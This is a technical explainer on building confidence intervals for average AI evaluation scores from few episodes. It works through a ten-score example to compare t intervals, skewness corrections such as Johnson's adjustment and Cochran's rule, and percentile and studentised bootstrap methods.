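# Confidence intervals for average AI evaluation scores from few episodes: Student's t and the bootstrap

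## What a confidence interval for an average score says

A confidence interval is a range of values calculated from a sample to estimate an unknown quantity. Its stated level, most often 95%, describes how reliable the method of calculation is. In artificial intelligence (AI) evaluation, the unknown quantity is usually an average score. A developer gives a system a set of questions or tasks, marks the results and averages the scores. The interval indicates how far that average may be from the one a much larger test would produce.

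Most published evaluations don't report a confidence interval. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of more than 400 papers on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks), and only 16% of those papers reported any statistics. The omission matters most for small tests, which are common because agents (systems that act over many steps) are expensive to run. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that taking one model through one long benchmark of computer use costs about $4,000. At that price, evaluators often settle for a few dozen tasks or a handful of runs. Student's t distribution and the bootstrap are two ways to calculate an interval from so few results.

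### Episodes, items and ten scores

An *episode* is one scored attempt by a system, such as answering a question, trying a task or playing a game. An *item* is the question or task itself, and a system may attempt the same item in several episodes. In this report, the *score* of an episode is a number from 0 to 1. Some tests allow partial credit, while others are graded only as pass or fail.

Scores on a single item can vary widely between episodes. On an expense reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores vary partly because language models choose their words partly at random. Evaluators can set temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, but scores still vary. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each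 on the same 500 programming tasks. At temperature zero, one agent solved 19.8% of the tasks in its worst run and 25.2% in its best.

Ten invented scores will serve as the running example. A system has attempted ten items once each, with these results:

0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0

They add up to 2.9, so the average is 0.29. The *standard deviation*, s, measures how widely the scores spread around that average:

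s = √[ Σ(score − average)² / (n − 1) ]

where n is the number of scores and Σ means "add up over all of them". Here the squared distances from 0.29 add up to 1.229. Dividing by 9 gives 0.137, which is the *variance*, and its square root gives a standard deviation of 0.370.

The standard deviation describes single episodes. An average moves less than a single episode does, because high and low scores partly cancel. The *standard error* is the estimated standard deviation of the average itself, over repeated samples of the same size:

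standard error = s / √n = 0.370 / √10 = 0.117

Repeated runs of real agents show the difference between the two. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of agents that make programs run faster, the reward of the same agent on the same task varied between runs by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, depending on the agent, while the score for the whole benchmark varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points. Because of the square root in the formula, halving the standard error takes four times as many episodes. This holds only if the episodes are independent and do not fall into clusters, such as several questions about one text.

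*Skewness* measures how lopsided a set of scores is. It is the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each difference, so a few very high scores make the skewness positive and a few very low ones make it negative. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of 0. The ten scores have a skewness of about 1.16 (with n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation). Seven of them are at or below 0.2, and two are near the top of the scale. Hard tasks with partial credit can easily produce this shape.

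### New items or new runs

The "repeated samples" in the definition of the standard error could come from running the same test items again or from drawing new items of the same kind. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, give the corresponding averages separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is a system's average on the fixed set of items in the test. *Generalized accuracy* is its average over all the items that could have appeared in the test. An interval's *target average* is whichever of the two it is meant to contain.

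The choice changes the standard error. Suppose a test has 40 items and a system attempts each one once. The system is certain to solve 20 items, certain to fail 10, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 10, so its expected average score is 25/40, or 0.625.

If the evaluator runs the same 40 items again, only the ten uncertain ones can come out differently. Each adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the variance of the number of items solved. The total variance is 2.5, so the standard deviation is 1.6 items and the standard error of the average is 1.6/40 = 0.040.

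If the evaluator instead draws 40 new items from a large stock with the same mix, each item has a 0.625 chance of success and adds a variance of 0.625 × 0.375 = 0.234. The total variance is now 9.4, so the standard deviation is 3.1 items and the standard error is 0.077. This is nearly double the earlier standard error, although the system and the number of episodes are the same.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general rule. The variance of the average over new items is

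(variance between items + average variance within items) / n

In the example, the variance of 0.234 consists of 0.172 between items, because some are harder than others, and 0.062 within items, because the system is inconsistent on ten of them. Running every item K times and averaging the results divides the variance within items by K but doesn't change the variance between items. Only using more items reduces the uncertainty that the variance between items adds to the average score.

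Real agents can be far more consistent than the one in the example, which widens the gap. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the model GPT-6 Astra five times on the same 50 desktop tasks. It earned full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on the other six in none. Its average score had a standard deviation of 1.79 points from run to run. If the 50 tasks were a random draw from a larger pool, the standard error of one run's pass rate over new tasks would be about 4.7 points. Averaging all five runs reduces the standard error to 0.8 points for the same tasks, but only to 4.6 for new tasks. The figures for new tasks are illustrative, because the researchers selected the 50 tasks to mirror a set of 295 rather than drawing them at random.

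The right target depends on the question being asked. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts the fixed set of items as the target when those particular items matter in themselves, as in a driving theory test whose questions are public or a list of important unsolved problems. Wang considers this target inappropriate for most evaluations, because people also read the score as a sign of ability on other questions. Miller starts from the same view and treats the questions in a test as a random draw from an unseen "super-population". With one episode per item, s/√n estimates the standard error when the super-population is the target.

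The same formula generally gives an interval that is too wide for the fixed set. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, summarises work by Keller and colleagues and illustrates this with results on a set of difficult science questions. It also notes that two systems may differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the wider population. An error bar is therefore hard to interpret if its caption does not name the target. From here on, the target is the average over new items unless stated otherwise.

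### The normal interval and the t interval

The simplest interval rests on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent scores follows an approximately normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In a normal distribution, 95% of the values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. Hence the *normal interval*:

average ± 1.96 × standard error

For the ten scores this is 0.29 ± 1.96 × 0.117, or [0.06, 0.52].

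There is a weakness here when n is small. The number 1.96 would be correct if the evaluator knew the true standard error, but the evaluator has only an estimate of it from the same few scores, and that estimate is often too low. The *t interval* allows for this with a larger multiplier from Student's t distribution:

average ± t × standard error

The multiplier depends on the degrees of freedom, which are n − 1 for a single average. The values below come from Purdue University's *Critical Values for Student's t-Distribution*. *Coverage* is the share of repeated samples in which an interval contains the target average. The last column gives the normal interval's coverage in the ideal case of normally distributed scores, where the t interval's coverage is exactly 95%.

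| Episodes (n) | t multiplier | Extra width over the normal interval | Coverage of the normal interval, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.776 | 42% | 88% |
| 10 | 2.262 | 15% | 92% |
| 30 | 2.045 | 4% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.984 | 1% | 95% |

With ten scores, the t interval is 0.29 ± 2.262 × 0.117, or [0.03, 0.55]. The choice between the two intervals matters a good deal with five episodes but hardly at all with a hundred. The t interval takes no extra computation.

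But evaluation scores are rarely normally distributed. The ten in the example cluster at the bottom of the scale. When scores are skewed like this, a small sample that misses the rare successes gives an average and a standard error that are both too low. A *bootstrap* doesn't assume a normal distribution. It draws many new samples from the observed scores, with replacement (so one score can appear several times), and takes the interval from the spread of their averages.

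Many charts of AI results show one standard error on each side of the average instead of either kind of interval. For the ten scores, that bar would be [0.17, 0.41]. Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that such a bar has a coverage of only about 68%, while readers tend to treat it as nearly certain to contain the true average. With samples of reasonable size, doubling the bar gives roughly a 95% interval.

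### What the 95% refers to

If a thousand evaluators each drew ten new items, ran the same system on them and calculated a 95% interval, about 950 of the intervals would contain the target average, provided the method's assumptions were true. The intervals would vary with the sample, but the target would be the same for all of them. The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the target. Any single interval, such as [0.03, 0.55], either contains it or does not. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, stresses that the percentage holds only if every assumption used in the calculation is correct.

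The 95% describes how often the method produces intervals that contain the target, not the probability that the target lies between 0.03 and 0.55. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes this mistake to a confusion between what an analyst knows before seeing the data and what the analyst knows afterwards, and suggests that "coverage procedure" would have been a more accurate name. Giving a probability for one particular interval also requires a prior distribution, which states how plausible each value of the target was before the test. Arawjo regards the distinction as largely irrelevant to practical decisions. That is reasonable for a large benchmark, where intervals computed with and without a prior are usually about the same, but less safe with a handful of episodes. For example, if a system passes three attempts out of three, the standard deviation is 0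 and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 1, although three passes are too few to be 95% sure that the system never fails.

A 95% interval also does not describe where 95% of the scores fall. Only five of the ten scores lie inside [0.03, 0.55]. The average from a second evaluation would fall inside the first evaluation's 95% interval only about 83% of the time, according to *On variation and uncertainty*. Both averages contain sampling error, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times that of a single average, and 1.96 standard errors of a single average equal only 1.39 standard errors of the difference. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found misunderstandings of confidence intervals in every population that researchers had studied, including people with long experience.

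If two methods both reach 95% coverage, the one with shorter intervals is better because it narrows down the true average more. If a method falls short of 95%, its short intervals understate the uncertainty. For example, the interval [0.28, 0.30] around the ten scores would look precise but would almost always miss the true average. The interval [0, 1] always contains the true average, but it is useless because it contains every possible average score.

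*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports simulations in which the true success rates were known. With three runs of each task configuration, the normal interval for a pass rate contained the true rate only 25% of the time, because it has zero width when all three runs pass or all three fail. The Wilson interval, a formula for pass rates that keeps some width even then, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

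In the other case, the intervals missed their target because they used only the variation between runs to make a claim about new tasks. When the bootstrap redrew only the runs, its intervals contained the average for the whole test suite 17% of the time. Redrawing the task configurations as well raised this to 56%, and redrawing the broader scenarios too raised it to 95%.

Coverage that is too low is harder to notice than a wide error bar, which is a reason to accept some extra width. Arawjo does this in evalstats, a software package for small evaluations, by choosing default methods that aim for coverage slightly above 95%. The package reports no statistics for samples of fewer than 15, so it would report none for the ten scores.

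## Theory of the t interval with few, skewed scores

The t interval has exactly 95% coverage for any number of scores n ≥ 2 if the scores are independent and normally distributed. Otherwise, the coverage can differ from 95% by an amount that depends mostly on n and the skewness of the scores. The formulas for this error are simple enough to apply to a published result with a pocket calculator.

### Normal scores

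Experimenters in the early 1900s treated s/√n as the true standard error and looked up their result in a normal distribution table. William Gosset, writing as "Student", objected in *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) that s becomes less reliable as the number of experiments falls.

The effect is large with five scores. If they come from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, s is smaller than σ in 59% of samples and less than half of σ in 9%. In that 9%, the normal interval extends less than 0.98 true standard errors to each side, so its coverage is below 67%. Samples with a large s do not make up for this, because coverage rises only from 95% to 99.7% when s is 1.5 times σ, but falls to 67% when s is half of σ. The normal interval's overall coverage is therefore only 88%.

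To find the right multiplier, Student studied how far the sample average lies from the target average, relative to the spread in the sample. In modern notation:

t = (average − target average) / (s / √n)

The interval contains the target whenever this *t statistic* lies between minus the multiplier and plus the multiplier. If every score lay twice as far from the target, the top and bottom of the fraction would both double, so σ cancels out. The distribution of t therefore depends only on n and on the shape of the score distribution. When scores are normal, the average and s are also independent, so a sample with a low average is no more likely than any other to have a low s. Student worked out the resulting distribution and printed tables for samples of 4 to 10. For one result from a sample of ten, the normal table gave odds of about 7,000 to 1 when the real odds were about 550 to 1, which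 Student called "a false feeling of security".

Student also tested the theory on real measurements. He wrote the heights and finger lengths of 3,000 criminals on pieces of cardboard, shuffled them and split them into 750 samples of four. The t values matched the theory closely for both measurements. But heights and finger lengths are nearly normal, so the test was little evidence about skewed data, for which Student had only an argument. He wrote that if the distribution is not normal, the average and the standard deviation will tend to rise together, so a large error in the average will often be divided by a large s, and the two will partly cancel. He concluded that the table would serve for most laboratory work.

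### Why skewness moves the interval

When scores are skewed to the right, Student's argument holds for samples with too many high scores but not for samples with too few. Too many high scores make both the sample average and s too large, so the interval is wide and usually still reaches down to the true average. Too few make both too small, so the interval is narrow and can end below the true average.

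The ten scores of the running example show how this happens. Suppose they are the entire population, so the target average is exactly 0.29, and an evaluator draws ten new scores from it, with each of the ten equally likely on every draw. The chance that the sample contains neither the 0.9 nor the 1.0 is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The other eight values have an average of 0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a typical sample without the two high scores gives a t interval of about [0.03, 0.22], well short of 0.29. Across all possible samples, the t interval lies wholly below the target in 9.7% of them and wholly above it in less than 1%. A correct interval would miss on each side 2.5% of the time.

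More data doesn't weaken the link between the average and s. For the exponential distribution, a standard right-skewed example with a skewness of 2, the correlation between the average and s² is about 0.7 in large samples. The effect on the t statistic does shrink as n grows, but slowly. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, gives an example from a dispute over telephone repairs. With 1,664 repair times, a 95% t interval still fell wholly below the true average 3.5% of the time instead of 2.5%. Reducing that excess from one percentage point to a quarter of a point would have taken about 16 times as many repairs.

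Hesterberg adds that if two of ten scores are very high, a good interval should reach further up. The high scores are evidence that the population has a long upper tail, which the sample may underrepresent. This is counterintuitive, because someone who sees those scores may suspect luck and want the interval to reach further down.

### Formulas for the error

Hall (1988), in *Theoretical Comparison of Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, put numbers on these errors with an *Edgeworth expansion*. This technique starts from the normal distribution and adds corrections, the largest proportional to 1/√n and the next to 1/n. For the t interval, keeping only the largest correction gives:

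chance of lying wholly below the target ≈ 0.025 + (skewness / √n) × (2z² + 1)/6 × φ(z)

Here z is 1.96 and φ(z), the height of the normal curve at that point, is 0.0584. The constants multiply to 0.0846, so the chance that the interval lies wholly below the target is roughly 0.025 + 0.0846 × skewness/√n. The chance that it lies wholly above the target is roughly 0.025 − 0.0846 × skewness/√n. When a system does well on nearly everything, the skewness is negative, so the interval tends to lie too high and overstate the system's performance.

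Because one side gains what the other loses, the largest correction has no effect on two-sided coverage. What remains is the smaller correction, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n:

coverage ≈ 0.95 − (0.247 × skewness² − 0.016 × excess kurtosis) / n

*Excess kurtosis* measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the fourth power of the standard deviation, minus 3, and it equals 0 for a normal distribution. Its coefficient is so small that the result usually depends mainly on skewness. Hoglund (1991) derived the coefficients above in *Bounds for the sample size to justify normal approximation*. Hall's table of coverage errors had no row for the t interval, so Owen (2025) added one in *Coverage errors for Student's t confidence intervals comparable to those in Hall* and got the same values.

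The ten scores have a skewness of 1.16 and an excess kurtosis of −0.24, which gives a coverage of about 0.92. Thirty exponential scores, with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6, also give 0.92. The coverages match because skewness divided by √n largely determines how well the t interval performs, and it is about 0.37 in both cases.

According to Hoglund's calculation, using 1.96 instead of the t multiplier lowers coverage by a further 0.277/n. A skewness of 1.06 lowers it by about the same amount, so replacing 1.96 with 2.262 for ten episodes with this much skewness removes only one of two errors of similar size.

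In unusual cases, very heavy tails push the t interval's coverage so far above 95% that the normal multiplier gives coverage closer to 95%. By Hoglund's formula, this happens only when the excess kurtosis is above roughly 8.5 + 15.5 × skewness². Pass/fail scores never meet this condition, because their excess kurtosis is always skewness² − 2. *An Investigation of the Large-Sample/Small-Sample Approach to the One-Sample Test* compared the two multipliers and likewise found t more robust in most cases. The exceptions were small samples with extremely high kurtosis or with skewness towards the side being tested.

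### Cochran's rule

The two-sided formula leads directly to a minimum sample size. Suppose an evaluator will accept a coverage of 94% instead of 95%. Ignoring kurtosis, 0.247 × skewness²/n must then be no more than 0.01, so n must be at least 24.7 × skewness². This is very nearly a rule that the statistician William Cochran gave for survey samples:

n > 25 × skewness²

Cochran offered his rule as a crude guide, and Kott and Levine (2024), in *Exploring a skewness conjecture*, still call it crude, but it has a sound basis. Sugden, Smith and Jones (2000), in *Cochran's rule for simple random sampling*, derived it from the Edgeworth expansion, first for an average with a known standard deviation and then for one with an estimated standard deviation. Simulations by Boos and Hughes-Oliver led to a somewhat stricter version, n ≥ 32 × skewness², for the same target of 94% coverage.

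For pass/fail scores the skewness follows from the pass rate p:

skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

At a pass rate of 90%, the skewness is −0.8/0.3 = −2.67, and Cochran's rule requires about 180 episodes, rising to about 430 at a pass rate of 95%. A pass rate of 10% requires as many episodes as 90%, because the skewness differs only in sign.

These numbers are for total coverage, in which errors on the two sides offset each other. Getting each side right takes far more data, because the error on one side shrinks like 1/√n instead of 1/n. Hoglund's bound for keeping each side within half a percentage point of 2.5% is n ≥ 286 × skewness². Hesterberg asks for a quarter of a point, which requires n of about 1,145 × skewness².

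| Requirement | Ten scores (skewness 1.16) | Exponential (2) | 90% pass rate (−2.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total coverage at least 94% | 34 | 100 | 180 |
| Each side within 0.5 points of 2.5% | 380 | 1,140 | 2,030 |
| Each side within 0.25 points of 2.5% | 1,500 | 4,600 | 8,100 |

*Episodes needed according to the expansion. The pass-rate column ignores the jumps between possible pass rates, discussed below.*

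Hesterberg prefers the stricter requirements because people almost always report a direction, such as that a new method is better, not merely different. For Hoglund, the choice depends on the interval's purpose, which seems a reasonable approach for AI evaluations. If an interval is meant to show roughly how uncertain a leaderboard score is, total coverage is enough. If a developer must show that a system succeeds on at least 80% of tasks, only the lower end of the interval matters, and that is the end that skewness makes unreliable when the pass rate is high.

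Cochran's rule is also hard to apply because it requires the skewness of the population, and evaluators know only the skewness of their sample. Hoglund suggests starting with a reasonably large sample, estimating the bound from it, and adding data until the sample is larger than the bound. With few episodes, the first estimate can be badly wrong. The skewness of n scores cannot exceed (n − 2)/√(n − 1), which is 2.67 for ten scores, so ten episodes can never give a bound above about 180, however skewed the population. For a system that passes 99% of the time, the rule requires about 2,400 episodes, but in nine out of ten samples of ten episodes the system passes every time, which leaves the sample skewness undefined.

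### Is n = 30 enough?

Many statistics courses teach a simpler rule that about 30 observations are enough for a t or normal interval, whatever the scores look like. The textbook chapter *Statistical validity conditions* sets the threshold at 25 and notes that other books prefer 30. By Cochran's rule, 30 episodes are enough if the skewness is below about 1.1 in either direction, which for pass/fail scores means a pass rate between 26% and 74%. The ten scores nearly meet this condition, and an interval from 30 such episodes would have a coverage of about 0.94. If the miss rate on each side must be within half a percentage point of its nominal value, the skewness can't exceed 0.32.

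So the rule works for two-sided intervals on tests of middling difficulty, if some inaccuracy is acceptable, but not for tests that a system nearly always passes or fails. Hesterberg (2008), in *It's Time To Retire the "n >= 30" rule*, calls the rule a relic of the time before computers. Owen (2025), in *Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean*, lists recommended sample sizes, which vary widely. One author thought that 10 observations might be enough, whereas Kohavi and colleagues needed at least 114,000 for some highly skewed data from online commerce. Owen notes that there is no sharp cutoff above which a sample is large enough.

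The rule may also be popular partly because the t distribution is close to normal with 30 or more degrees of freedom. *When the normal approximation for Student t isn't good enough* (2008) puts the error in the approximate probabilities below 0.005. This is a reason not to worry much about choosing between 1.96 and 2.045, but only if the t statistic follows a t distribution, which it doesn't when the scores are skewed.

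### Johnson's adjustment

If the expansion describes the error, it can also correct it. In 1978 Johnson proposed adding the missing skewness term to the t statistic:

adjusted t = t + k(2t² + 1), where k = skewness / (6√n)

Hesterberg gives a simple interval based on the same idea, in which t is the usual multiplier:

average + (s/√n) × [k(1 + 2t²) ± t]

The adjustment moves the interval towards the long tail without changing its width. For the ten scores, k is 0.061 and the shift is 0.68 standard errors, or 0.08, so the t interval of [0.03, 0.55] becomes [0.11, 0.63]. Hesterberg estimates that, for exponential scores, the adjusted interval needs about 220 observations to bring the miss rate on each side within a quarter of a percentage point of its target, while the ordinary t interval needs more than 4,800.

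Hoglund cautions that the correction generally improves coverage on each side of the interval but not two-sided coverage, because the term it removes already cancels when the two sides are combined. An evaluator who cares only about two-sided coverage therefore gains little from it.

The adjustment also has a mathematical defect. The squared term means that the adjusted t does not always rise when t rises, so, as Boik (2006), in *Accurate confidence intervals in regression analyses of non-normal data*, explains, it cannot always be turned into a confidence interval. Five scores with a skewness of 1.4 make the problem visible. At a confidence level of 95%, the lower end of the adjusted interval is 1.06 standard errors below the average. At 99% it is only 0.08 standard errors below, although a higher level of confidence should never bring an end of the interval closer to the average. Hesterberg's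 remedy is to hold the limit constant beyond the turning point. Hall later added a cubic term:

adjusted t = t + k(2t² + 1) + (4/3)k²t³

The slope of this version is (1 + 2kt)², which is never negative, so the adjusted value never falls as t rises.

Neither version can correct for high scores missing from the sample. In the typical sample without the 0.9 and the 1.0, the remaining scores have a skewness of about 0.9. The adjustment moves the upper end of the interval from 0.22 to 0.24, still below the target of 0.29. The bootstrap corrections for skewness have the same limitation because they also estimate the shape of the distribution from the sample.

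### Where the expansion fails

All these formulas leave out terms that are negligible only when n is large. With ten scores, the one-sided formula gives a 5.6% chance that the interval lies wholly below the target and an impossible −0.6% chance that it lies wholly above. Including the 1/n correction changes these to 7.3% and 1.1%. The exact figure for the lower side is 9.7%, and the true coverage is about 0.90 instead of the predicted 0.92. Owen writes that the methods differ most, and theory explains least, when samples are small, so researchers still have to study these cases numerically.

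Heavy tails are a separate problem, because the expansion requires the average cubed and fourth-power distances from the mean to be finite. Hall and Jing (1995), in *Uniform Coverage Bounds for Confidence Intervals and Berry-Esseen Theorems for Edgeworth Expansion*, state conditions of this sort for their error bounds. These averages are always finite for scores between 0 and 1, but running times and costs have no upper limit, and a few enormous values can dominate their mean. Entropic Thoughts' *It Takes Long to Become Gaussian* illustrates this with the sizes of files on a computer. For 30 files picked at random, a normal approximation put the chance that their total size would exceed 16 megabytes at 0.8%, while the actual chance was 4.8%. The author chose this data because he expected slow convergence, so the example doesn't show what is typical.

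Pass/fail scores break a different condition, and evaluators meet this problem far more often. The expansion assumes a smooth distribution, but the pass rate over 30 episodes can take only 31 values. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 90%. After 29 passes in 30 episodes, the t interval begins at 0.898 and includes 0.9. After 30 passes in 31 episodes, it begins at 0.902 and excludes 0.9. The probability of getting exactly 30 passes in 31 episodes is 13%, so the extra episode lowers the t interval's coverage from 95.6% to 82.8%. The expansion gives about 89% for both. Student had a similar problem with heights he had recorded to the nearest inch. In three of his samples, all four men fell into the same group, so s was zero and t was infinite.

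Hoglund's bound for such data takes these jumps into account. To keep the total error of the normal interval for a pass rate within about one percentage point, it requires

n > 34 / (p(1 − p))

This gives about 380 episodes at a pass rate of 90%, twice as many as Cochran's rule. At 50% it gives 136, although the skewness there is zero and Cochran's rule sets no minimum. The bound assumes the least favourable position of the jumps, so many smaller samples will do better than it suggests. Partial credit lowers the bound considerably, because the bound depends on the size of the steps between possible scores relative to the standard deviation. For scores in tenths, like those in the running example, it is only about 3 episodes.

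Owen cites a 1956 theorem by Bahadur and Savage, which shows that no useful interval for an average can guarantee its coverage for every possible distribution. But if every score is known to lie between 0 and 1 and the episodes are independent, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval with at least 95% coverage for any n and any shape of distribution. This interval is wide, running from 0 to 0.72 for the ten scores.

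## Theory of the bootstrap interval with few scores

The t interval takes its multiplier from Student's table, which assumes normally distributed scores. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, instead treats the observed scores as the whole population and draws new samples from them.

The averages of these samples centre on the original average (0.29 in the running example), not on the target. A bootstrap therefore cannot improve the estimate, as *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* stresses. It can only indicate how accurate the estimate is. It also cannot make up for rare successes missing from the sample.

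Several methods turn the new samples into an interval. The percentile bootstrap is the simplest and is very common in AI evaluation. Hall compared seven methods and found the studentised bootstrap and the BCa bootstrap the most promising.

### The percentile bootstrap

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n scores at random from the n observed scores, with replacement. This is one *resample*.
2. Calculate its average.
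3. Repeat the first two steps many times, usually between 1,000 and 10,000.
4. Sort the averages. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

One resample of the ten scores might be 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, with an average of 0.23. The next might contain the 0.9 three times and have a much higher average.

For the average score, a formula gives nearly the same answer without any resampling. Let b be the standard deviation of the resample averages and k = skewness/(6√n), as in Johnson's adjustment. The ends of the interval are then approximately

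average + b × [k(z² − 1) ± z]

where z is 1.96. For the ten scores, b is 0.111 and k is 0.061, so the interval is about [0.09, 0.53]. The t interval was [0.03, 0.55].

### Why the percentile interval is too short

The percentile interval is shorter than the t interval for two reasons. First, b is only √((n − 1)/n) times the usual standard error, s/√n, because resamples are drawn from the n scores, whose variance is the sum of the squared distances from their mean divided by n instead of n − 1. Second, the percentiles of a roughly normal set of averages lie about 1.96 standard deviations from the centre. The t interval uses a larger multiplier to allow for the uncertainty in s, which the percentile method ignores.

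Multiplying the two factors gives the width of the percentile interval relative to the t interval:

√((n − 1)/n) × 1.96/t

| Episodes (n) | √((n − 1)/n) | 1.96/t | Width relative to the t interval | Coverage, normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 85% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 93% |
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 94% |

The coverages are for an interval of exactly this width centred on the average. The percentile interval itself has slightly lower coverage, because the skewness of a small sample varies by chance and moves the ends of the interval even when the population is symmetric.

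With very few scores, the range of the data also limits the coverage of the percentile interval. No resample average can be lower than the lowest observed score or higher than the highest, so the interval always lies within that range. DiCiccio and Efron (1996), in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, mention that for n normal scores the range contains the true average with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. For five normal scores that is 93.75%, so no choice of percentiles can reach 95% coverage.

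The bootstrap standard error can be much too small when an evaluator resamples separately within categories, because the error then depends on the size of each category, not the total number of scores. In an example from Hesterberg, a British government department surveyed welfare fraud with two people in each stratum. A bootstrap within strata would have multiplied the standard error by √(1/2), making it 29% too small, however many strata there were. A benchmark with two tasks in each category would have the same problem.

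Drawing more resamples makes the bootstrap interval more repeatable but does not correct its narrowness. The ten scores take only six different values, so there are just 3,003 possible resamples if order is ignored, and a computer could go through them all. More random resamples bring the result closer to the interval from that complete calculation, which is itself too narrow. Hesterberg calculates that it takes about 15,000 resamples to be 95% sure that a nominal 2.5% tail contains between 2.25% and 2.75% of the complete set, and suggests 10,000 for routine use. Hall (1986), in *On the Number of Bootstrap Simulations Required to Construct a Confidence Interval*, proved that the coverage error of the studentised bootstrap shrinks with n at the same rate for any number of resamples, provided the confidence level is a multiple of 1/(resamples + 1). For a 95% interval, 39 resamples would satisfy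 this condition, although so few can make the interval longer.

The narrowness has simple remedies. Drawing resamples of n − 1 scores instead of n corrects b exactly. Hesterberg's *expanded percentile interval* corrects for both causes by using percentiles further out in the tails. With ten scores it uses the 0.86th and 99.14th percentiles, which by the formula above gives about [0.06, 0.59]. With five scores it uses the 0.1st and 99.9th.

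### A third of the skewness correction

When scores are skewed to the right, the t interval lies too low. The percentile interval reaches further up than down, which is the right direction, but not far enough. According to the Edgeworth expansion, the midpoint of the interval should move towards the long tail by

(2z² + 1)/6 × skewness/√n = 1.45 × skewness/√n

standard errors. The percentile bootstrap moves it by

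(z² − 1)/6 × skewness/√n = 0.47 × skewness/√n

which is about a third as much. For the ten scores, the midpoint moves by 0.02 when it should move by 0.06.

The shortfall arises because the percentile method accounts only for the skewness of the resample averages, not for the correlation between the average and s. That correlation makes the t statistic twice as skewed as the average, in the opposite direction, and makes its mean negative.

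The telephone repair data show the three sizes of correction in a sample large enough for the theory to work well. With 1,664 repair times, the t interval extended 0.701 hours either side of the sample average. The percentile interval extended 0.683 hours below and 0.718 above, and the studentised bootstrap interval 0.646 below and 0.762 above. Hesterberg estimates that the percentile interval lay wholly below the true average 28% more often than it should, compared with 39% for the t interval.

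A fourth method, the *reverse percentile* or basic bootstrap, makes the skewness problem worse. It assumes that the error of the original average has the same distribution as the error of a resample average, which produces the mirror image of the percentile interval around the original average. For the ten scores, the interval is about [0.05, 0.49]. It extends further below the average than above it, although the long tail is above. Hesterberg advises against using this method.

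### The studentised bootstrap

The studentised bootstrap, also called bootstrap-t, keeps the t statistic but replaces Student's table with one made from the data:

1. Draw a resample and calculate both its average and its standard error.
2. Calculate t* = (resample average − original average) / resample standard error.
3. Repeat many times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of t*.
4. The lower end of the interval is the original average minus the 97.5th percentile times the original standard error. The upper end is the original average minus the 2.5th percentile times the original standard error.

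In the last step, the lower percentile of t* sets the upper end of the interval, and the upper percentile sets the lower end. A very negative t* comes from a resample whose average is too low and whose standard error is too small. If the real sample is like that, the target lies many standard errors above its average, so the upper end of the interval must extend that far.

For large n, the result is close to Johnson's adjusted interval with 1.96 in place of the t multiplier, so it includes the full skewness correction. For the ten scores, this gives about [0.12, 0.58].

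Ten scores are too few for this approximation. The chance that a resample contains none of the three highest scores (0.4, 0.9 and 1.0) is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. Such resamples have averages around 0.09 and very small standard errors, so their t* is typically around −7. Since they make up more than 2.5% of resamples, the 2.5th percentile of t* falls among them, at about −6.3. The upper end of the real studentised interval is therefore 0.29 + 6.3 × 0.117, or about 1.02, which is higher than any possible score. The lower end is about 0.09, so after the evaluator cuts the interval off at 1, it rules out only averages below that.

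Owen identifies the same mechanism in general. When a resample leaves out the extreme observations, its standard deviation shrinks, its average looks like an outlier, and the tails of t* become very long. The resulting intervals have good coverage, but they are long, and their length varies a lot between samples.

Tied scores can make the interval infinitely long. If every score in a resample is the same, its standard error is zero and t* is infinite. When all n scores are different, the probability of such a resample is n¹⁻ⁿ, or one in a billion for ten scores. It is much more likely with pass/fail scores. Suppose a system passes 27 episodes out of 30. A resample contains only passes with probability 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, so the 97.5th percentile of t* is infinite and the interval has no lower end. The same happens whenever ten or more episodes include one, two or three failures, because the probability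 of a resample without failures is above 2.5%. With four failures, that probability is always below 2.5%. This method is therefore unsuitable for the pass rate of a nearly perfect system.

Owen proposes a version that avoids infinite intervals. In an ordinary resample, each score's weight is the number of times it was drawn, which is often zero. Owen instead gives each score a random weight from a Beta(1/2, 3/2) distribution, multiplied by 4. These weights are often close to zero but never equal to it, so the resample standard error is zero only if all the original scores are equal. The weights' mean, variance and skewness are all 1, which are the values a bootstrap needs to correct fully for skewness in large samples.

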